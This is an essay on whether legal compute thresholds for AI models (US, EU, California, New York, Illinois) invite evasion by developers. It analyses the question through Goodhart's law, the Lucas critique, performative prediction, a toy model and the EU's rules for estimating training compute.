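# Do Compute Thresholds Undermine Themselves? Goodhart's Law, the Lucas Critique and AI Scaling

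## How did training compute become a target for law and business?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and since 2023 lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have relied on that tendency to set compute thresholds. A developer that trains a model with more compute than the threshold must, for example, test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents.

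Economists have long distrusted arrangements of this kind. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The Lucas critique, from the American economist Robert Lucas, is the argument that relations estimated under one policy can change under another because people adjust their choices to the policy. By the same reasoning, developers facing a compute threshold would probably look for ways to increase capability without adding to the compute that is counted. If they find enough of them, compute and capability decouple, meaning that a given amount of training compute no longer predicts the capability it used to predict. This is hard to test because training methods become cheaper and better every year with or without a law, and ordinary progress looks much the same in the data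 as evasion would.

### Counting operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as an integer and an exponent. People often confuse FLOP, a quantity of computation, with FLOP per second, the speed at which chipmakers rate their products. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car travels.

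*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in most of the American rules, would occupy roughly 10,000 such chips for a year. In practice it would take longer, because chips seldom run at their rated speed.

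Developers do not need to count operations one by one. For a language model a simple approximation does the job:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the active ones are those the model uses to process a given token (some designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time). Tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per active parameter per token. When the model predicts the next token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working back from the error to calculate how to correct each parameter takes about twice as many, another 4.

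Llama 3.1 405B, for example, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all active. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. That is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26.

A developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can calculate C in advance, which helps regulators who want early notice. The developer can also choose N and D so that C falls just below a legal threshold.

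### What scaling laws predict

The case for treating training compute (C) as a sign of capability rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its training compute, size or data. Loss measures the model's error. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is low when the token that came next had been given a high probability.

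Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted an early version in 2020. In their formula loss falls as a power of compute, L(C) = (C₀/C)^α, where C₀ is a fitted constant and α is about 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so each tenfold increase takes off about 11%. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated size from data in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

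E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should reach a loss of about 1.94. With ten times the compute, and the increase spread evenly over model size and data, the predicted loss drops to about 1.86.

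Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.94 or 1.86 whether a model can find a flaw in a bank's software or help someone culture a pathogen. The formulas have no term for any particular ability or for harm, which also depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet. Heim and Koessler claim only that improvements in loss tend to go with improvements in capability. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Pistillo and colleagues add that performance sometimes jumps in ways the smooth curve doesn't predict.

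A, B and the exponents also depend on the architecture, training procedure and data used to estimate them, so a better procedure has a different curve. Two models trained with 10^25 FLOP, one in 2023 and one in 2026, may therefore perform differently.

### Why regulators settled on compute

Training compute is attractive as a legal measure because it can be calculated with a simple multiplication while a model is still being planned. Heim and Koessler accept that direct tests of capability track risk better, as does effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method relative to a reference method. But a regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and effective compute is hard to measure. The number of users is easy to understand but is known only after release.

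Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and it can confirm the total without revealing the customer's code or data. Compute also tracks cost. Pistillo and colleagues point out that cutting-edge training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities, small firms and individual researchers. It would be much harder to exempt them with a rule based on, say, a model's intended purpose.

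Heim and Koessler also think compute thresholds are hard to get around, an advantage that bears directly on Goodhart's law. They argue that a developer that cuts its training compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a less capable model, and so a less risky one.

Heim and Koessler state that the argument holds only for a given architecture and training algorithm. A developer that improves its method while cutting its compute may lose no capability. They grant that algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a method gets from each unit of training compute, keeps rising, but they class this as the field's gradual progress rather than active circumvention. That seems right for improvements that every developer would adopt anyway, but less obviously right for a developer that chooses among methods with a legal threshold in mind. The finished model does not show whether its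 developer chose a method for that reason.

Partly for this reason, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention, and tests of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs. In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk at all and warned that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the thresholds' limited role. This answers the objection that thresholds are crude, since an initial filter can be crude. It does less to answer the objection that they will become obsolete, because a risky model that stays below the threshold would never be tested.

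### The legal lines

AI companies were among the first to ask for a compute threshold. In May 2023 Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a threshold of capability "or resources like compute" as a starting point for governing superintelligence. Microsoft suggested in the same week that a compute threshold might be the best option available, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. On 30 October that year President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set the first working threshold at 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that level. The research group Epoch AI put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

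The EU chose a lower threshold and gave it a different legal role. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. In a recital to the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the legislators described training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and wrote that the threshold should change over time, so they did not assume a fixed relation between compute and capabilities.

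California took two attempts to pass a law with a compute threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, set the threshold at 10^26 operations when he introduced it in February 2024, and legislators later added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which also used 10^26 operations as a threshold.

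SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Any developer over the compute threshold must publish a basic report on each new model. The heavier duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, lists what legislators had dropped to win over opponents: compulsory audits, a lower revenue test of $100 million, and a maximum penalty of $10 million, which was reduced to $1 million. From 2027, a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, including the compute threshold.

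New York and Illinois followed California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate includes the 10^26 threshold, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a revenue test identical to California's. Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states rely on transparency,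 safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Rule | Date | Line | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government of training plans; report on the security of the model's weights; share results of adversarial safety tests | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Heim and Koessler; Pistillo and colleagues |
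| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Heim and Koessler |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties with revenue over $500 million | All: a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: a public safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
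| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, with amendments in March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; large developers have revenue over $500 million | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, broadly as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine; Morrison Foerster |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 6 July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, with later fine-tuning; heavier duties with revenue over $500 million | All: a report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: a filed disclosure statement, a safety framework and yearly independent audits | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audits start on 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

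The laws differ in which operations count towards the total, and they differ widely in their penalties. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $300 million. California's cap is $1 million per violation. If developers respond to these thresholds, the European one gives them a much stronger reason to do so. The Commission's AI Office has also begun to use its powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models in the systemic-risk category (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

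The American thresholds still cover few models. Only a handful had passed 10^26 FLOP when Illinois acted, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expected about 30 to have done so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Such growth would be unsurprising, since Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which means tenfold growth in about 20 months. However, the state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

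### Why companies watch the same number

Companies made compute a target before any government did, partly for financial reasons. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Such predictions can give some reassurance to investors asked to pay for a very large training run. Sam Altman made the commercial case explicitly in a February 2025 essay, arguing that developers could keep spending more and keep getting predictable gains.

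Developers also use compute as a selling point. When xAI launched Grok 3 in the same month, it advertised ten times the compute of earlier leading models. A large figure helps a developer appeal to investors and customers, but compute thresholds give it a reason to report a small one. Because of these opposing incentives, a change in what companies disclose about compute is not necessarily a response to the law.

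Some developers have also used compute to trigger their own safety work. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for a new round of tests for dangerous capabilities with every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute includes gains from better methods, which none of the legal thresholds count.

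## What do Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique predict for a compute threshold?

Charles Goodhart coined his law half in jest, after one of his own equations failed. In 1970, as an economist at the Bank of England, he estimated how the amount of money people hold depends on their incomes and on interest rates. The relation looked stable for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for sterling M3, a broader one that includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used his results to argue for ending direct limits on bank lending, because a stable relation would let it control the amount of money through interest rates alone.

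The Bank lifted the limits in 1971, and the equation for sterling M3 broke down in the boom of 1972 and 1973. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to the banks' new freedom to compete for large deposits. They bid deposit rates so high that some companies could borrow money and redeposit it at a profit, which inflated M3. The equation for M1 held. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his original paper, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". Britain did not publish monetary targets until 1976, so a change in the rules for banks broke the M3 equation before M3 was a formal target.

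Other countries had similar trouble, and it was almost always worst with the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart therefore proposed that any regular pattern in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and is more sweeping, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency. In a reference entry that a blog republished as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart described his original as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

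He also accepted that the oil shock and inflation of 1973 and 1974 would have disturbed the figures anyway. But an oil shock should disturb every measure of money, and only a response to policy should affect the one the authorities watch more than it affects the rest. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a study by the economist Andersen that found this difference across a range of developed economies. However, central banks tended to choose whichever measure had been most stable until then, and the best performer in a group has usually been a little lucky, so some of its later decline would have happened without any targeting. The same may be true of training compute, which legislators chose partly for its good record.

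### The Lucas critique

Goodhart's observation had little theory behind it. Robert Lucas provided the theory in 1976. Economists at the time estimated large models from past data and ran them with different policies to see which worked best. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas objected that the numbers in these models summarise decisions that households and firms make partly based on the policy they expect. A new policy changes those decisions and therefore the numbers, so a model can forecast well for years under one policy and still be useless for choosing another.

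One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observation that output tends to be high, and unemployment low, when inflation is high. In simplified notation, his explanation is:

y = y* + s·b·(π − πᵉ)

Here y is the logarithm of output, y* is its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The parameter b measures how readily producers shift work from one period to another, which depends on technology and tastes. The parameter s is the share of an unexpected price rise that sellers attribute to demand for their own goods rather than to general inflation.

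Suppose inflation has averaged 2% and everyone expects 2%. In a year when it reaches 4%, output rises by about 2·s·b percent, and an economist with data from many such years will find a reliable trade-off. A government that then aims for 4% every year gets the extra output only until people come to expect 4%, when π − πᵉ falls to zero. If its policy also makes inflation more erratic, s shrinks, because sellers learn that a higher price probably reflects general inflation. Lucas expected policy to change people's behaviour in these ways but to leave b, a technical fact, much the same.

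A policy's effect also depends on how long people expect it to last. Lucas estimated that a tax credit for investment would have about 4.5 times as much effect on firms' plans if they expected it to come and go as if they thought it permanent, because they would hurry to invest while it lasted. The future of the American compute thresholds is uncertain because California may revise its figure and Congress may override the state laws. A developer that expects a threshold to disappear might delay a large training run, while one that expects it to stay has more reason to invest in methods that keep its training compute below the threshold.

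### Four variants of Goodhart's law

People now use "Goodhart's law" for several kinds of failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure can occur even if no one reacts to the threshold. If a measure equals the goal plus some noise, selecting the cases with the highest measure also selects cases with a lot of noise. Some models will exceed 10^26 FLOP because their developers used compute wastefully, and those models will be less capable than is typical for that much compute.

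Extremal failure occurs when a measure goes beyond the range in which its relation to the goal was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The drafters of President Biden's order were also extrapolating, since they set their threshold above the training compute of every model publicly known at the time.

In the causal variant, the regulator breaks the link by acting on the measure itself, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. This hardly applies to the current thresholds, which leave developers free to choose how much compute they use. A hard cap on compute would be closer to this variant.

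The adversarial variant involves people with goals of their own, and it fits compute best. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which officials paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. More generally, a regulator attaches a reward or penalty to a measure, and someone changes a cause that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant. The breeders changed a cause of the measure itself, the number of cobras, whereas an AI developer would keep the measure (compute) low and raise another cause of capability, such as algorithmic efficiency.

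*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of this scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters here because a compute threshold undermines itself only if developers react to it. Noise makes the threshold imprecise, but that noise existed before the threshold became law.

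El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further pressure on the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Their proofs concern someone maximising a measure, so they apply only loosely to a developer staying under a threshold, but the distinction is still useful. A compute threshold would fail weakly if it no longer separated the most capable models from the rest, and strongly if it pushed developers to discover cheaper methods that let more people afford dangerous models.

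### What a law can and cannot change

One reply to Goodhart and Lucas is that scaling laws are closer to engineering than to economics. With a fixed architecture, dataset and training procedure, a developer that uses 10^25 FLOP will reach the same loss whether or not a parliament has passed an AI Act. Heim and Koessler rely on this fact when they argue that compute thresholds are hard to get around.

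But a compute threshold relies on the relation between compute and capability across the industry. A regulator that knows only a model's training compute has to infer its capability from what other developers have achieved with similar amounts. Those results depend on the developers' choices of data, training method and model size, as well as on the engineering. Since each method has its own curve, the industry pattern is a collection of points from many curves. A law can therefore change the pattern by changing which methods developers use, even though it cannot change any method's curve.

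The reply therefore answers part of the critique. The curve for a fixed method plays the same role as b in Lucas's example, so a developer that cuts compute does lose capability if no better method is available. Lucas and his followers hoped to protect their own models in a similar way, by building them on tastes, technology and resources, which they expected policy to leave unchanged. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), an economics blog post, calls their confidence "mind-boggling". AI gives a specific reason to doubt that technology is independent of policy. Developers pay researchers to look for new methods, and a legal threshold could influence what they look for.

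But compute is expensive, so developers already want methods that save it. A threshold makes a difference only for methods that would not otherwise be worth the cost.

### A toy model

A simple formula shows how much depends on that cost:

K = log₁₀(C) + log₁₀(A)

K is an index of capability, C is training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency (unrelated to the constant A in the formula for loss). For the reference method, A = 1, so K is the logarithm of compute. Doubling A raises K as much as doubling C does.

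Suppose a developer wants a model with K = 26.3, which takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP with the reference method. A legislature then imposes a costly duty on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer can instead use 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP, which contributes 25.98 to the index, and make up the missing 0.32 by raising A to about 2.1. The model is as capable as before, and the duty does not apply.

A regulator relying on the old relation would infer K = 25.98 and conclude that the model was slightly less capable than those the law covers. Because fewer models now cross the threshold, the regulator could also conclude that the law had discouraged the development of highly capable models, although there are as many with K = 26.3 as before. Goodhart noted that authorities with a target often want to show success and may tolerate manipulation that helps them show it.

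The table adds two other developers, one with a smaller model in mind and one with a much larger one.

| Capability wanted (K) | Compute without the rule (FLOP) | Compute with the rule (FLOP) | Efficiency used with the rule (A) | Capability the old relation implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.8 | 0.63 × 10^26 | 0.63 × 10^26 | 1 | 25.8 |
| 26.3 | 2 × 10^26 | 0.95 × 10^26 | 2.1 | 25.98 |
| 27.0 | 10 × 10^26 | 10 × 10^26 | 1 | 27.0 |

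The developer that wants K = 27 would have to raise A to about 10.5 to stay below the line. If that is too difficult, it crosses the line and complies. The regulator is then wrong only about the model in the middle. But if the better method spreads to all three developers, the old relation will be wrong everywhere.

The middle developer will raise A to 2.1 if that costs less than the money it saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that compute costs $1 million per 10^24 FLOP and the legal duty costs $5 million. The larger training run costs $200 million and the smaller one $95 million, a saving of $105 million. If raising A costs less than $105 million, the developer will do it with or without a law. If it costs between $105 million and $110 million, the developer will do it only because of the law. Above $110 million, complying is cheaper. So the law changes the developer's choice only if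 raising A costs more than the compute it saves, but by less than the cost of the duty.

In California this band is probably narrow. A developer that already tests its models and publishes the results would pay little extra to comply, and the penalties are small. A company pays for its safety framework largely once, however many models it has, so a company with one model above the threshold saves little by keeping the next one below it. The EU's duties and fines are heavier, which should make the band wider. The cost of a duty also includes delays, legal exposure and bad publicity, which are difficult to price.

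Developers already close to the threshold lose the least by evading it. A developer that had planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP can cut this to 0.95 × 10^26 and lose only 0.04 on the index, even if it makes no improvements to compensate.

### What developers' responses would look like

If developers respond like the one in the middle row, the data should show three changes. Training runs should bunch just below the threshold, with more of them there than a smooth distribution would produce. Developers should shift towards inputs the law does not count. And the relation between compute and capability should change after the rule, especially near the threshold.

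One precedent is the "corset", a scheme the Bank of England imposed on British banks three times between December 1973 and June 1980. If a bank's interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate, it had to place a share of the excess with the Bank of England and earn no interest on it. That share rose from 5% for a small excess to 50% for a large one. The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982) reviews the results.

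Few banks paid substantial penalties until early 1980. This is consistent with banks keeping just under the limit, but it is weak evidence of bunching because demand for loans fell during the first two periods, and a bank with little reason to grow would have stayed below the limit anyway.

The evidence of substitution is much better. Instead of taking a deposit and making a loan, a bank could guarantee a customer's promise to pay, known as a bill, and the customer could then sell the bill to an investor. For the investor, the bill was about as safe and easy to sell as a large bank deposit, but the corset did not count it. Bills held outside the banks grew from £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980. After the Bank abolished the corset, they fell below £500 million.

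AI developers can choose from several uncounted inputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists inference compute (the computation spent when a trained model is used), distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) concentrates on inference compute. A developer can improve a model's performance without further training by having it reason at length, or by generating many answers and selecting among them. Counting such inputs would not necessarily solve the problem. The Bank of England considered including bills in the corset but thought that business might then have moved into forms that were harder to measure, such as direct lending between companies.

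The relation between the measure the government controlled and the one it targeted also changed. From 1976 the government targeted growth in sterling M3, but the corset limited interest-bearing deposits. M3 tended to grow faster than those deposits while the corset was on, and the gap tended to close when it was off. Between July 1977 and June 1978, with no corset, the deposits grew by 21% and M3 by 14%.

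When banks expected the corset to return, they also seem to have built up deposits in advance to start from a higher base, so the authorities backdated the base. Any comparison of AI models before and after a law has to allow for the same kind of anticipation. Developers had known about the 10^26 figure since October 2023, more than two years before the first state law took effect.

### Telling a response from drift

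Changes of this kind can also come from drift, the ordinary improvement in methods that happens without any rule. If the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, as *Beyond Training* reports for the most demanding benchmarks, A will rise from 1 to 2.1 in about eight months without any law. Lucas wrote in a footnote that some changes in his parameters came from new technology and were not responses to policy.

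Drift, by contrast, should raise the capability of models trained with 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP as well as those near 10^26, because better methods help at every scale. Better methods also give developers no reason to stop just below a legal line. A developer that doubled its efficiency would be more likely to keep using 2 × 10^26 FLOP and aim for K = 26.6. Bunching just below the line is therefore the clearest sign of a response to the law. Substitution is more ambiguous, because inference compute and distillation are commercially attractive anyway. It would be evidence of a response only if it were greater among developers close to a threshold, or where the duties are more expensive.

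Repeal provided good evidence about the corset's effects, since most of the uncounted bills disappeared once banks no longer needed them. Repealing a compute threshold may provide weaker evidence, because a developer that has found a more efficient training method will keep using it after the law is gone. If capability per unit of compute stayed high after a repeal, the law might still have caused part of the rise.

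### Performative prediction

Computer scientists have modeled these problems mathematically. They call a prediction performative if acting on it affects the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Economists had worried about this long before. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes how Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that published economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves. Three scholars replied that a forecast could in principle match the outcome it causes, as long as outcomes vary continuously with forecasts.

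Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, represent the reaction with a distribution map, D(θ). For each decision rule θ, the map gives the population of cases that would result if someone adopted it. With compute, θ could be a rule for judging capability from FLOP, and D(θ) would be the models that developers train once they know the rule. Perdomo and colleagues then define two kinds of good rule:

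Stable: θ_S = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_S)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Optimal: θ_O = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

ℓ(Z; θ) is the error that rule θ makes on case Z, E is the average over the population, and argmin picks the rule with the smallest average error. A stable rule is the best one for the population that it has itself produced, so new data give no reason to change it. An optimal rule has the smallest error after people have reacted. The two can differ, because a rule that looks better for today's population may produce a worse population tomorrow.

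The framework includes cases in which people change their features to get a better verdict. Someone with feature x chooses a new value x′ to maximise u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), the benefit of the verdict minus the cost of the change. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, applicants adjust features such as their number of open credit lines, but their likelihood of default stays the same. Similarly, the developer in the toy model changes its compute but keeps its capability.

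A natural response is to keep re-estimating the rule from new data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this leads to a stable rule if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the rule, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the error function. In their simulation, re-estimation settled within a few rounds when the reaction was weak but did not settle when it was too strong.

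Sharp cut-offs can prevent re-estimation from settling. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 if it is below. Re-estimation then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. No stable rule exists, although predicting one half gives the smallest error.

A compute threshold could produce a similar cycle. Suppose the developer that wants K = 26.3 is willing to pay for efficiency up to A = 3. When the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the developer stays just below it. The regulator notices and lowers the threshold to 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP, where staying below would require A to exceed 4. The developer goes back to using 2 × 10^26 FLOP and complies. The regulator then finds no highly capable models below the threshold, so it raises the threshold to spare smaller firms, and the developer goes back below it. A threshold of 0.65 × 10^26 FLOP would have ended the cycle, but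 to find it the regulator would have to know how much the developer was willing to pay.

Accurate prediction may still be possible. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict social events accurately, regardless of how the predictions influence them, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. A regulator might correctly predict that models just under 10^26 FLOP have K = 26.3 and still have no power to impose duties on them.

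*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating the study of performative prediction as Goodhart's law under another name. One difference is that predictions can also fulfil themselves, and a compute threshold might partly do this. If the duties are a nuisance, developers will cross the threshold mainly when they expect a very capable model. High compute would then become a more reliable sign of high capability, though low compute would become a less reliable sign of low capability.

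However, the theory covers only the response to a rule. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map stays fixed, so that adopting the same rule at different times produces the same population. This assumption fails for AI. Developers facing a 10^26 threshold in 2026 have better methods than those who faced it in 2023, so they would train more capable models below it even if none were trying to avoid the law.

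## What counts as training compute, and how much room do the rules leave?

In the toy model, training compute was an exact number. In practice developers estimate it, and two honest estimates for the same model can fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold. A developer can then avoid the law's duties by choosing the lower estimate, without changing the model. Capability per unit of compute would appear to rise in the data, even though only the accounting had changed.

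### Two ways to estimate compute

The formula C ≈ 6ND works from the model's structure and data. The other common method works from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

In this formula, N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in 6ND), L is the training time in seconds, and H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of the peak speed that the chips achieve. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that 6ND gives for the model.

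Developers may use either method under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

Utilisation is hard for outsiders to estimate. It usually lies between 20% and 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Even the regulators have changed their estimates. In an April 2025 draft of the guidelines, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, they assumed 56% utilisation for an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, and calculated 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In the final version they assumed 50% for what appears to be the same model,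 and calculated about 10^23 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If one method gives 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP, the other could easily give 1.19 × 10^25, and whether the model exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 then depends on the method. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both figures and use the geometric mean, which in this case is just over the threshold, but the Commission lets each developer choose which method to use.

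Some disagreements come from misusing the formula 6ND. Sparse models, such as those with a mixture-of-experts design, use only a few of their subnetworks to process each token. Suppose a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP if N counts only active parameters and 5.4 × 10^25, fifteen times as much, if it counts all of them. The lower figure is right because the chips do no arithmetic for idle parameters, and a careful hardware estimate would confirm it. The April draft specified active parameters. The Commission wrote "total number of model parameters" in the final text, but recommended the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Developers of sparse models must instead count the operations in each pass through the model.

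Low-precision arithmetic can cause errors in the hardware method. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers but enters the 16-bit speed for H will report about half the true figure, while 6ND gives the same answer for any number format. Many training runs mix formats, so no single value of H is exactly right. When a chip handles several formats at once, Erben and colleagues suggest using the speed for the shortest one, which tends to overestimate the total. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so using shorter numbers saves a developer time and money but doesn't lower its legal total.

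The Commission also accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The April draft was stricter and presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. Under the 30% margin, a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true figure of 1.04 × 10^25. The margin does not entitle a developer to subtract 30% from a number it believes. The developer must also document its assumptions, though an outsider would struggle to tell whether it believed them or chose them because they lowered the estimate.

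### What the Commission counts

The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. A recital explains that this covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model). The Commission turned this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gave examples of what they can leave out.

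| Activity | Does it count? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | The developer estimates the total before the main run starts and must notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross the threshold |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Includes further training by the same developer after release |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Includes samples that the developer discards |
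| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes | The developer adds up the compute behind all the weights |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They improve the model only through what people learn from them |
| Evaluations and adversarial safety tests | No | They measure the model without improving it |
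| Training reward models, which score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning | No | |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No | |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | The chips do this work, so a raw hardware estimate includes it |

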